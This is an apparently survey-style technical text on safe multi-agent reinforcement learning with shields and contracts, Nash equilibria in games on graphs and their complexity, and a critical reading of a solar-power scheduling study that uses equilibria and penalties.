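Most of the cars have no shield if each car is considered alone, because the car behind might crash into it and leave it damaged and stationary, unable to control its distance to the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car's shield assume that the car behind won't crash into it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the proof can start there and work forwards. In general, the agents need an order in which each relies only on guarantees from earlier agents. This prevents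 circular arguments in which two agents' guarantees depend on each other.

Computing separate shields was much faster than computing a joint one. For three cars, the researchers stopped the joint computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 metres, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine learning agents in a line of ten cars could use copies of it.

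The agents then learned one at a time, starting with the car behind the front one, so that each could adapt to the trained behaviour of the car ahead. The researchers compared this method, which they call cascading learning, with a single learner that chose actions for all the cars, and with MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents, here with no shield but with penalties for unsafe states. The second test was a chemical plant with ten storage units. None may overflow, and the two that supply consumers may not run empty. Costs measure the distances between cars in the platoon and purchases from outside suppliers in the plant.

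| Method | Lowest cost, ten cars | Lowest cost, chemical plant | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | 172 | yes |
| One joint learner with shields | slightly below 71,871 (random driving) | 292 | yes |
| MAPPO without shields | 16,854 | 291 | no |

In the platoon, the best MAPPO result corresponds to an average gap of about 19 metres, compared with 29 metres for cascading learning, but driving that close risked a crash. Many other MAPPO runs ended with costs above 100,000, mostly because of safety penalties. In the plant, cascading learning was safe and had the lowest cost. The shields took less than a second to compute because each unit's shield was computed on the assumption that the unit's suppliers would not run empty.

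Brorholt and colleagues had to write the guarantees by hand, and cascading learning works only if the agents' dependencies contain no cycle. Because each agent minimises its own cost, the total cost may not be the lowest possible. Learned agents don't always act optimally, so the method does not rely on Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. It uses a shield, which protects the system even when an agent has learned badly.

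Some tasks require agents to make promises to each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each agent's shield must allow for anything the other agent might do, both agents have to choose 0, which rules out (1, 0). If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

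Adalat and colleagues call a set of promises a contract and check all its promises together. Their algorithm looks for a set of states in which every agent has an allowed action and every combination of allowed actions keeps the system inside the set. If the starting state is in this set and the promises together imply the safety specification, the contract is safe even when its promises depend on one another. A learning algorithm then tries different safe contracts and favours those that give the team a higher reward.

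In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until somebody reaches the goal. Without promises from the door holders, its shield has to keep it out of the doorways. For the chosen specifications, no ordinary set of independent shields exists in this environment or in two of the others. In the largest environments, the search covered up to 12,001 contracts and found up to 390 safe ones.

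The agents in these tests keep their promises because the designer installs shields that block any action that would break one. But private dam companies choose their own control programs. A company that can earn more by breaking a promise may leave the shield out, unless someone can enforce the contract or the other companies' strategies make breaking it unprofitable.

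## Nash equilibrium in games on graphs

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy. Bruyère compares it to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it. According to Brice, the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot used the idea in 1838 under another name, and John Nash gave a more general definition in 1951. Nash proved that games described by a table of payoffs always have an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. Most algorithms for games on graphs look for equilibria in pure strategies instead.

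### One deviation at a time

Let σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) be a strategy profile, and let σ₋ᵢ stand for the strategies of everyone except player *i*. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

*f*ᵢ(outcome of σᵢ′ and σ₋ᵢ) ≤ *f*ᵢ(outcome of σ).

A strategy σᵢ′ that violates this inequality is a profitable deviation. If the players minimise costs, the inequality points the other way.

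The definition has different quantifiers from that of a winning strategy.

| | What the designer fixes | Which behaviour it covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning strategy | one player's strategy | every combination of strategies of the others | that player meets its objective |
| Nash equilibrium | every player's strategy | every change of strategy by a single player | that player does not gain by the change |

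An equilibrium therefore does not protect against two players changing their strategies together, or against one player making a mistake that hurts everybody. A player can also lose in an equilibrium if that player could not have won by changing strategy alone.

In a two-player zero-sum game where one player wins and the other loses, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when one of them is a winning strategy. Suppose (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium in which player 1 wins. Player 2 can't gain by changing strategy, so it loses whatever it plays against σ₁, which means that σ₁ is a winning strategy. Conversely, if σ₁ is a winning strategy, it forms an equilibrium with any strategy of player 2, because player 1 already wins and player 2 loses against σ₁ whatever it plays.

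The two players can't both have winning strategies in the same game, so all its equilibria have the same winner. If that winner is player 1, an engineer can use player 1's strategy from any equilibrium against any opponent.

The two-step example, in its version without Exploit, has neither of these convenient properties. Its four profiles have the following payoffs.

| | Player 2 plans Help | Player 2 plans Refuse |
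|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Go | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 chooses Stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

(Go, Help) is an equilibrium because both players get the highest payoff in the game. (Stop, Refuse) is also an equilibrium. If player 1 switches to Go, player 2 refuses and player 1 still gets 0. If player 2 switches to Help, nothing changes, because player 1 has already stopped. Refuse is a non-credible threat because player 2 would lose its own payoff by carrying it out, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude such threats.

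The two equilibria have different payoffs, and taking player 1's strategy from one and player 2's from the other does not give an equilibrium. In (Go, Refuse), player 2 would gain by helping, and in (Stop, Help), player 1 would gain by going. So if two companies each compute an equilibrium and install their own part of it, they have to agree on which equilibrium to use. Otherwise the combined system may not be in equilibrium.

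Sometimes every equilibrium is worse for all the players than some other outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Yet both would serve less time if neither confessed.

### Leaving the agreed play

A strategy specifies a move after every history, so even a small game can have infinitely many strategy profiles, and an algorithm can't check them one by one. It can instead look for a suitable play, then work out what the players must do to deter each other from deviating from it.

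*Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (Brihaye, Haddad and colleagues, 2016) uses this method for games in which every player wants to reach a target vertex at the lowest cost. Each edge has a whole-number weight for each player. A player's cost is the sum of that player's weights along the play until it first reaches a target, or infinity if it never does.

Let π be the play that the players have agreed on. Suppose player *i* alone leaves it, and let π′ be the path up to and including the first vertex after the deviation. From there, the others can treat player *i* as an opponent. In the coalition game *G*<sub>i,π′</sub>, player *i* tries to reach a target at the lowest further cost, while all the others together try to make that cost as high as possible or keep *i* away from the targets altogether. The value of this zero-sum game is the lowest further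 cost that player *i* can secure. The play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every player *i* and every such deviation π′,

costᵢ(π) ≤ costᵢ(π′) + value(*G*<sub>i,π′</sub>).

The left side is player *i*'s cost for staying on the agreed play. The right side is the cost it has accumulated by the end of the deviating step, plus the further cost the coalition can force on it. Suppose staying costs 7, and player *i* has accumulated a cost of 3 by the end of the deviating step. If the coalition can force a further cost of 5, deviating costs 8 in total, so player *i* doesn't gain by it. If the coalition can force only 3 more, deviating costs 6, so π can't be an equilibrium outcome.

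Every equilibrium outcome satisfies the inequality. Suppose instead that π is an equilibrium outcome but the right side is smaller for some deviation π′. Player *i* can then follow π up to the point of departure, leave it along π′, and play a strategy from the coalition game that keeps its total cost below costᵢ(π) whatever the other players do. This bound also holds when the others play their equilibrium strategies, so player *i* has a profitable deviation, which contradicts the assumption that π is an equilibrium outcome.

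Conversely, suppose that π satisfies all the inequalities. Let each player follow π for as long as everyone else does. If player *i* leaves it, the others switch to their best joint strategy in the coalition game, called a punishment strategy. Player *i*'s cost is then at least costᵢ(π′) + value(*G*<sub>i,π′</sub>), which is no less than its cost on π. No player gains by leaving, so these strategies form an equilibrium with outcome π. Brihaye and colleagues compare the result to the folk theorem for repeated games, a classical result in economics whose proof also relies on punishment.

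The same argument covers some games with simultaneous moves, as long as every player can see who chose which action. In the coalition game, the coalition must then choose its actions first, and player *i* replies. This order favours player *i*, but it is correct because we test for an equilibrium by holding the others' pure strategies fixed and letting player *i* choose the best reply.

In turn-based games with payoffs, the condition takes a simpler form. Bruyère shows that, for most common payoff functions, a play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, at every vertex on it, the owner gets at least as much from the rest of the play as it could secure there against the coalition of the others. Applied to the two-step example, the condition gives these results:

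- Go, then Help: player 1 gets 1 and could secure only 0. Player 2 gets 1, which is also what it can secure at its own vertex. The play is an equilibrium outcome.
- Stop: player 1 gets 0, which is all it can secure, and player 2 never has to move. This play is an equilibrium outcome too.
- Go, then Refuse: player 2 gets 0 at a vertex where it could secure 1, so the play is not an equilibrium outcome.

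### One zero-sum game per player

Brihaye and colleagues turn the inequality into a procedure for finding an equilibrium.

1. For each player, solve the game against the coalition of all the others and find an optimal strategy.
2. Let π be the play that results when all the players use these strategies.
3. Check the inequality for every deviation from π.
4. If it always holds, compute the punishment strategies and add them to the profile.

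Finding π in a ten-player game thus requires solving ten zero-sum games rather than searching through all combinations of ten strategies. Each is an ordinary two-player game on the original graph, so existing solvers can handle it. An attractor computation works for a reachability objective, and a parity-game solver works for a parity objective. The players can have different kinds of objective, since each game involves only one player's goal and its opposite. Faster two-player solvers therefore also speed up the search for equilibria.

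Step 3 is necessary because the play from step 2 can fail the test. In the two-step example, player 1 can secure only 0 against player 2, so both Stop and Go are optimal. Player 2 can also secure only 0 from the start, because an opponent in player 1's position would stop. Help and Refuse are therefore both optimal in player 2's game, so step 1 might return Go and Refuse. Step 3 rejects the resulting play because player 2 could have helped.

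The remedy is to look for strategies that are optimal from every vertex, including vertices that a sensible opponent would never let the play reach. Player 2 can secure 1 at its own vertex, so its strategy must then choose Help there. If player 1's strategy is Go, the procedure finds the equilibrium (Go, Help). If player 1's strategy is Stop, the play still passes the test, and step 4 replaces Help with the punishment Refuse and returns (Stop, Refuse). The equilibrium that the procedure finds is therefore not always a good one.

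Bruyère gives two conditions under which a play found in this way always passes the test. Both sides of every coalition game must have positional strategies that are optimal from every vertex, and adding the same prefix to two plays must never reverse a player's preference between them. Under these conditions, each player is still following an optimal strategy at every vertex of the play, so it gets at least what it could secure from there. Mean-payoff and parity games satisfy both conditions.

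The equilibrium also needs little memory. If all the strategies in step 1 are positional, the play follows a finite path into a loop, which it repeats forever. Besides the fixed punishment strategies, each player only has to remember where the play is on this route and, after a deviation, who deviated first. For a graph with |*V*| vertices and *n* players, |*V*| + *n* memory states are enough. Players generally need some memory, because they may have to respond differently at the same vertex depending on whom they are punishing.

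### When equilibria exist

Pure equilibria exist in broad classes of turn-based games. Bruyère's survey reports existence results for all games with Borel win-or-lose objectives and for the standard quantitative games, such as those in which players maximise a long-run average or a discounted sum. For these games, synthesis will always return some equilibrium, even when a controller has no winning strategy.

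This guarantee can fail when players move simultaneously. Brihaye and colleagues describe a matching game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* at the same time, and then the game ends.

| | Player 2 chooses *a* | Player 2 chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses *a* | costs (1, 0) | costs (0, 1) |
| Player 1 chooses *b* | costs (0, 1) | costs (1, 0) |

In every cell, one player has a cost of 1 and could reduce it to 0 by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. If both players toss fair coins, each has an expected cost of ½ and neither can lower it, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

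However, simultaneous moves don't always cause this problem. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) studies games in which the players bid simultaneously for the right to move the token. Each player has a budget of whole coins. The highest bidder moves the token and divides the winning bid evenly among the others. If a fixed order of the players at each vertex settles ties and decides who gets any leftover coins, the game is determined for every division of the players into two coalitions. Avni and Murra use this to prove that a pure equilibrium always exists when objectives are win-or-lose.

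The tie-breaking rule can affect whether a coalition has a winning strategy. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 play against players 3 and 4, and everyone has one coin. In a tie between two players, player 1 beats 4, player 4 beats 2, player 2 beats 3, and player 3 beats 1. If the first coalition lets player 1 bid, the second can respond with player 3. If it lets player 2 bid, the second can respond with player 4. Letting both bid also fails, and the second coalition's plans can all be countered in a similar way. Neither coalition has a winning strategy because each would need to know the other's bids in advance.

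Turn-based games can also lack an equilibrium because costs can fall without limit. Suppose a single player must eventually reach a target but lowers its cost by 1 each time it goes round a loop first. Going round *n* + 1 times is always better than going round *n* times, but going round forever means never reaching the target, which has infinite cost, so no strategy is best.

Brihaye and colleagues also give a two-player example in which neither player can force its own cost down without limit. Player 1 moves at vertex A and player 2 at vertex B. Each can pass the token to the other or end the game by moving it to the target C. The play starts at A, and every round trip to B and back lowers both players' costs by 1.

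| How the play ends | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 moves to C after *n* round trips | −*n* | −(*n* + 1) |
| player 2 moves to C on the *n*th visit to B | −*n* | −*n* |
| the token never reaches C | infinity | infinity |

Suppose player 1 plans to end the game after *n* round trips. If it passes the token once more instead, either player 2 ends the game or the token comes back and player 1 ends it. In both cases player 1's cost is −(*n* + 1), so waiting lowers its cost. Player 2 has the same reason to wait at B. But if both wait forever, player 1 can lower its cost to 0 by ending the game at once. In every play, therefore, some player can lower its cost by deviating, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

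Neither player alone can exploit the falling costs, because the other can end the game at its next turn. They can reach very low costs only together, and whoever is due to end the game always prefers to play another round.

Brihaye and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists in turn-based games of this kind if no player can accumulate unlimited rewards, meaning that for each player *i* there is a number *b*ᵢ such that the player's running total never falls below −*b*ᵢ on any finite path. This condition holds if the graph has no cycles before the target, for example because the game covers a schedule with a fixed number of steps.

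The proof converts the game into one without negative weights, for which researchers already knew that equilibria exist. The new game records a player's unused rewards as credit. A later cost uses up this credit first, and the player incurs only what is left. When the play reaches the target, the player incurs a cost of *b*ᵢ minus any remaining credit. Adding a constant to every weight would not work, because it would raise the cost of long plays more than that of short ones.

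For example, let *b*ᵢ be 3 and suppose a player's weights on the way to the target are −2 and 5. The first step gives the player a credit of 2, the second adds 5 − 2 = 3 to the cost, and the final payment is 3. The total is 6, which is 3 more than the original cost of 3. The cost of every play that reaches the target increases by the same amount, so the player's preferences and the equilibria stay the same.

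### Equilibria with required payoffs

An engineer who asks for any equilibrium of the two-step example might get (Stop, Refuse), in which neither player achieves its goal. The constrained existence problem therefore sets a lower bound *x*ᵢ and an upper bound *y*ᵢ on each player's payoff. The problem is to decide whether there is an equilibrium that satisfies these bounds. With lower bounds of 1 for both players, the only solution in the example is (Go, Help). Upper bounds are useful for checking a system. For instance, if no equilibrium satisfies an upper bound of 0 for player 1, then player 1 succeeds in every equilibrium.

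For Büchi and parity objectives, an algorithm can apply the condition on outcomes directly. It first chooses a set of winners that meets the bounds. It then deletes every vertex that a losing player controls and could win from against the coalition, because an equilibrium play cannot visit such a vertex. Finally, it searches the remaining graph for a play that satisfies the objectives of exactly the chosen winners. Each step can be fast, but with *n* players there may be 2ⁿ sets of winners to try.

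Reachability games show why the problem can be hard. A logical formula made of clauses can be turned into a game on a graph, where the play passes through the variables one after another and visits either "true" or "false" for each. One player, who is indifferent to the outcome, chooses the route. Each clause has its own player, who wins if the play visits a value that makes the clause true. If all the clause players win, no player can gain by deviating, so an equilibrium in which they all win exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

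This construction fails for Büchi objectives. If the route leads back to the start, the play can visit "true" in one round and "false" in the next, and so reach every clause player's target infinitely often, whatever the formula. In general, a play can keep going round a region in which every vertex is reachable from every other and visit all the targets there infinitely often, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm possible.

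The table below gives the complexity of constrained existence for turn-based games and pure strategies. Bruyère lists the results for the first four kinds of game, and Brice proves those for discounted sums and energy. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves the last result.

| Game | Constrained existence |
|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete |
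| Büchi | solvable in polynomial time |
| Parity | NP-complete |
| Mean-payoff | NP-complete |
| Discounted sum | not known to be decidable |
| Energy | undecidable |
| Stochastic | undecidable |

For parity and mean-payoff games, the bounds make all the difference. Without them the answer is always yes, since an equilibrium always exists.

For discounted sums, Brice shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding, given two numbers *a* and *b*, a discount factor and a target *t*, whether some infinite sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s has a discounted sum of exactly *t*. No known algorithm always answers this old question. Brice gives a procedure that eventually detects when no suitable equilibrium exists, but it runs forever when there is one.

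In an energy game, every edge adds to or subtracts from each player's store of energy. Each store starts at 0, and a player wins if their store never falls below 0. Brice proves undecidability by using the stores to simulate a two-counter machine, a device that can add 1 to either of its counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is 0. Two counters are enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

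The test for 0 is the difficult part of the simulation, because moves in an energy game can't depend on how much energy a player has. Brice uses the players' incentives instead. Two players, here called the tester and the checker, each have an amount of energy equal to the counter. At each test, the tester declares whether the counter is 0.

- If the tester declares a positive counter when it is 0, the next step subtracts 1 from its store and it loses. It would have done better to stay in a safe loop at the start of the game.
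- If it declares 0 when the counter is positive, the checker has enough energy to leave for a vertex where it wins. It will do so, because it loses if the machine halts.

Each of the two counters has its own tester and checker, and a fifth player loses only if the simulation reaches the machine's final state. An equilibrium in which the fifth player loses must therefore contain a correct simulation of a machine that halts. Conversely, if the machine halts, the players can simulate it correctly, and this gives such an equilibrium. An algorithm for constrained existence could solve the halting problem. A program that searches for equilibria will still eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if none does.

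Ummels and Wojtczak prove that no algorithm can decide whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1. The problem remains undecidable when players are restricted to pure strategies, or even to pure strategies with finite memory. It becomes decidable when strategies have no memory. For positional strategies, it is in NP. For stationary strategies, which may be random but depend only on the current vertex, it can be solved in polynomial space.

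*ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) considers an approximate version for stationary strategies, which allows an error of ε in both the equilibrium and the bounds. This problem is NP-hard, and a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve it. Ummels and Wojtczak also found a polynomial-time algorithm for parity objectives with a bounded number of priorities when every player must either win or lose with probability 1.

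Randomized strategies can cause undecidability even when the game itself contains no chance. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) proves that, in mean-payoff games with simultaneous moves, whether a Nash equilibrium exists is decidable for pure strategies but undecidable for randomized ones.

The problem can remain decidable under more general preferences. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, describe each player's preferences by a finite automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. This covers players with several goals that they can't always rank, and even cyclic preferences, where a player prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A player who could choose freely among these three would always want to switch, so an equilibrium may not exist. Bruyère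 and colleagues again describe the equilibrium outcomes through the games between each player and the coalition of the others. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists, with or without constraints, is PSPACE-complete. The best earlier algorithm took doubly exponential time.

### When nobody knows who deviated

To punish a player for deviating, the other players must know who deviated. This is easy in a turn-based game, since only the owner of a vertex chooses the edge taken from it. When several players move at once, the others may see an unexpected state without knowing who caused it.

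Suppose two dam companies agree to hold back their water. If only one releases it, the river rises, and the grid operator must buy power from one of the two companies. That company gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0. If neither or both release water, nobody buys power and both get 0. The operator gets 0 in every case, so it is willing to follow any plan.

If the operator can see which company released its water, it can punish that company by buying from the other, which keeps both to the agreement. But if it sees only the river, it must respond in the same way whichever company released its water. The company it plans to buy from then gains by releasing its water, so no pure equilibrium has both companies holding back.

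In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) handle such cases with the suspect game. They assume that players see the states but not each other's actions, an assumption they consider realistic for distributed systems. After an unexpected step from state *s* to state *s*′, a player is a suspect if it could have caused the step by changing only its own action. Later steps can clear suspects but never add new ones. In the dam example, both companies are suspects once the river rises.

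The suspect game has two players, Eve and Adam, and starts with every player of the original game on the list of suspects. Eve tries to show that a given play π is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam tries to refute this. In each round,

1. Eve proposes an action for every player of the original game.
2. Adam chooses the next state. If he chooses the one that Eve's actions lead to, the list of suspects stays the same.
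3. If he chooses a different state, only the suspects who could have caused that step alone remain on the list.

Eve wins if the resulting play is no better than π for any player who remains a suspect forever. If no suspects remain, she wins because no single player could have caused those steps. In the dam example, Adam makes the river rise, and Eve must choose which company the operator buys from. Either choice benefits one of the two suspects, so Adam wins.

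Bouyer and colleagues prove that π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when Eve can propose actions that produce π as long as Adam goes along with them, and can win from every point where he might choose another state. The players can then use Eve's strategy both to follow π and to respond to a deviation. Her responses must work against all the remaining suspects at once. As with coalition games, this reduces the problem to a two-player, turn-based, zero-sum game, but in the suspect game a single opponent represents every possible deviator.

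Bouyer and colleagues show that the suspect game is only polynomially larger than the original game if the original lists the result of every combination of actions. This holds even though the list of suspects could be any subset of the players. If *k* players are suspects after the same step, each had at least two actions to choose from, so the original game already lists at least 2ᵏ combinations for that state.

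They use this construction to show that constrained existence with simultaneous moves is still NP-complete for reachability objectives and solvable in polynomial time for Büchi objectives. Parity objectives are somewhat harder, since a polynomial-time algorithm would need to send one batch of queries to an NP oracle. If the moves are given by compact formulas instead of a full list, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability and Büchi objectives.

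One motivation for this work was timed games, in which all players choose a delay simultaneously and the one with the shortest delay moves. The method requires pure strategies and a game without chance. If random rainfall can also raise a river, for example, a high water level no longer proves that someone has broken the agreement.

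## Houses that share solar power: an equilibrium used as a schedule

The schedule that is best for a group of households sharing solar power may be bad for some of them. An industrial partner of CASSTING supplied such a case, in which eight houses with solar panels can use each other's electricity or buy it from the public grid. Brihaye and colleagues used their method of solving one zero-sum game per player to look for a schedule that keeps energy imports as low as possible and that no house has a reason to leave. They published the study at the project's final event, a workshop in Eindhoven in April 2016 (Brihaye, Delahaye and colleagues, 2016, *Proceedings Cassting Workshop on Games for the Synthesis of Complex Systems*).

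### The model

The model divides a day into 96 quarter-hours. All houses produce the same amount of solar energy in a given quarter-hour, and the controllers know this amount in advance. The houses cannot store energy. At the beginning of the day, each house submits a list of tasks, such as running a washing machine, with an interval in which each task should run. Every task needs a known amount of energy and takes one quarter-hour.

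A global controller collects the lists, computes a schedule and sends each house its part. A local controller in each house then runs the tasks. It has data only on its own house's production and needs, and it can ignore the schedule. In the model, a house chooses only when to run its tasks, and its purchases and sales follow from that, although CORDIS describes the households as players who buy, sell and consume energy.

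Each vertex of the game records the current quarter-hour and the tasks the houses have finished. In every step, each house chooses which tasks to run. Each step advances time by one quarter-hour, so the graph has no cycles. The play reaches its target when every house has finished all its tasks.

### Two houses and two time slots

Brihaye and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two houses and two time slots. Each house produces 4 units of energy in slot 1 and 2 units in slot 2. House 1 has a task that needs 4 units, and house 2 has one that needs 5. Each task can run in either slot.

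Suppose first that the houses cooperate to import as little as possible. This gives a game with one player, whose cost in each slot should be the energy that the group imports. The study's formula for this cost does not match its description. The printed formula is min(0, demand − production), and the text explains that a negative number means imported energy. But demand minus production is negative when the group has energy to spare. A player who minimised the printed cost would run both tasks in slot 2, because this leaves 8 spare units in slot 1 and so gives the lowest cost, −8. It also imports more than any other schedule. Swapping demand and production does not help, since imports would then count as negative costs and the player would still seek them out. The cost that fits the aim is

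max(0, demand − production).

With this correction, the four possible schedules compare as follows.

| House 1's task | House 2's task | Slot 1: demand − production | Slot 2: demand − production | Units imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | slot 1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |
| slot 1 | slot 2 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| slot 2 | slot 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| slot 2 | slot 2 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 |

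The best schedule for the group runs house 2's task in slot 1 and house 1's task in slot 2. The houses then import nothing and have 3 units left to sell, which matches the study's answer.

House 1 has a reason to object to the import-free schedule. Houses pay an internal price for energy from a neighbour and an external price for energy from the public grid. Under this schedule, house 1 sells one unit to house 2 in slot 1 and buys two units in slot 2, so overall it pays for one unit. If it ran its task in slot 1 instead, its own panels would cover all 4 units and it would pay nothing. But house 2 would then be one unit short in slot 1, with no neighbour to buy from, and the group would have to import that unit.

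We calculate the bills for all four schedules using two invented prices, an internal price of 1 and an external price of 2, and ignore any income from selling energy to the public grid. A negative bill is income.

| House 1's task | House 2's task | House 1's bill | House 2's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | slot 1 | 0 | 2 |
| slot 1 | slot 2 | −2 | 4 |
| slot 2 | slot 1 | 1 | −1 |
| slot 2 | slot 2 | 4 | 6 |

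The two bills in each row add up to what the group pays for imports. House 1 does better in slot 1 whatever house 2 does, since it pays 0 instead of 1 or earns 2 instead of paying 4. House 2 also does better in slot 1 whatever house 1 does. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, both houses run their tasks in slot 1 and the group imports one unit. This holds for any positive prices.

These bills follow the study's description of the example because the printed billing formula is also wrong when the group has a surplus. The formula counts spare energy as a negative import at the external price, so in slot 1 of the import-free schedule it would charge 8 to house 1 for supplying energy and pay 2 to house 2 for using it.

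### From simultaneous choices to a schedule

To take the houses' interests into account, Brihaye and colleagues use each house's bill, instead of imported energy, as its cost in the game. The houses choose their tasks at the same time, so the game may have no pure equilibrium. The researchers therefore make the houses move one after another within each quarter-hour and compute the bills after the last move. The resulting turn-based game has no cycles, so costs can't fall without limit, and the researchers' existence theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium.

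They then solve each house's game against all the others, which gives a strategy σᵢ that secures the lowest bill house *i* can guarantee. In the example, house 1 could pay 4 in slot 2 but pays nothing in slot 1. House 2 could pay 6 in slot 2 but pays at most 2 in slot 1. Both houses therefore choose slot 1, and the procedure returns the equilibrium that imports one unit rather than the schedule that imports none.

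This calculation assumes that every house has to run its task in one of the two slots, which the study's definition does not require. A house's cost is infinite unless everyone finishes, so a hostile coalition could give any house an infinite cost by never switching on its members' appliances. Real neighbours are unlikely to leave their own laundry undone to punish someone, so it makes sense to exclude this move.

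Making the houses take turns can also change who does well. The matching game has no pure equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously, but if they take turns, whoever moves second can always get a cost of 0, so the modeller's choice of order decides the winner. In the solar case, no house can see what the others are about to do, so a local controller could not use a strategy that relies on moving second. The two-house example happens to avoid this problem because both houses prefer slot 1 anyway. The study's method has the houses move in a fixed rotation, while its implementation uses a random order at each step, because the version of PRISM available at the time could solve only turn-based games.

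### A penalty instead of punishment

The houses can't carry out punishment strategies because they don't observe each other. Brihaye and colleagues instead have the global controller add a penalty to the bill of any house that departs from σᵢ. The penalty equals the lowest bill the house could guarantee in its game against all the others.

This is enough as long as a house's bill after deviating is not negative. Let *w* be the bill that house *i* can guarantee. If everyone follows the schedule, house *i* pays at most *w*, because σᵢ keeps its bill at or below *w* whatever the others do. If it deviates, it pays a penalty of *w* plus its new bill *d*. Since *d* is not negative, the total is at least *w*, so the house can't gain.

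Brihaye and colleagues make the stronger claim that a deviating house pays at least 2*w*. This doesn't follow, because *w* is the lowest bill the house can guarantee against hostile neighbours, and its bill may be much lower if they just follow their schedules. The weaker bound is sufficient, but it holds only if the bills exclude income. A house with *w* = 1 that could earn 3 by deviating would still be 2 ahead after paying the penalty. In the two-house example, house 1 can guarantee a bill of 0, so its penalty for deviating is also 0. This does no harm, because house 1 already prefers its assigned slot, but a penalty of 0 could not make it accept the import-free schedule.

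### Results for two to four houses

Brihaye and colleagues used PRISM to compute the lowest collective energy requirement, treating all the houses as one player. They then computed a strategy for each house, added the penalties, and evaluated the combined strategies. PRISM could not export strategies in a form they could reuse, so they modified it. The table compares the houses' own strategies with the cooperative schedule, with each row averaging ten cases.

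| Houses | Tasks | Difference in total energy | Average difference in bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.0 | −8.08% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0 | −17.15% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0 | −13.07% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0 | −29.73% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0 | −14.89% |

If the energy column measures imports, which the researchers set out to minimise, the group imported no more than necessary under selfish scheduling in all 50 cases. But in the study's own two-house example, the houses import one unit more than necessary under the same method, so the result isn't general. How often this happens depends on how the researchers chose their cases, which they don't explain.

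The lower bills are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include what a house pays for energy but not what it earns by selling it. If two schedules run the same tasks and import the same amount of energy, they also export the same amount, so at constant prices the group pays the same under both. In that case, the reported savings must come from houses buying less from each other, which reduces their neighbours' earnings by the same amount.

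Such bills can be misleading, as the two-house example shows. If only purchases count, the import-free schedule costs 2 for house 1 and 1 for house 2. Running both tasks in slot 1 costs them 0 and 2. The combined bill falls by a third, from 3 to 2, even though the group now imports a unit it did not need before. If sales between the houses are also counted, the group's cost rises from 0 to 2.

The industrial case has eight houses, but the results cover only up to four. A likely reason is the size of the model, which has to distinguish every possible set of finished tasks. With eight houses and three tasks each, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, such sets. Over 96 quarter-hours, that gives up to 1.6 billion vertices, before counting the extra steps for taking turns. This is far more than PRISM-games could handle in the 2017 measurements.

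The table also doesn't show how well the penalties work, because the houses follow both of the schedules it compares. Brihaye and colleagues cautiously conclude from the lower bills that there is "(hopefully) less inclination" to deviate.

### An equilibrium of a different game

Punishment strategies and penalties both deter deviations, but only penalties change the players' payoffs. In the two-step example, Go followed by Refuse is not an equilibrium outcome, because player 2 would gain 1 by choosing Help instead. If a designer charges player 2 one unit for choosing Help, player 2 no longer gains by switching, so the same play becomes an equilibrium outcome of the modified game, though still not of the original.

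Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) make this distinction explicit in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*. In their model, an outside authority called the principal adds a tax τ(*s*, *a*) to the cost of a combination of actions *a* in state *s*. This gives a new game 𝒢<sup>τ</sup>, and they ask whether the principal's goal holds in at least one of its equilibria or in all of them. They also prove that taxes that depend on the history of the play can achieve more than fixed ones. An example of a history-dependent tax would be a charge that applies only to a house that has already broken its schedule.

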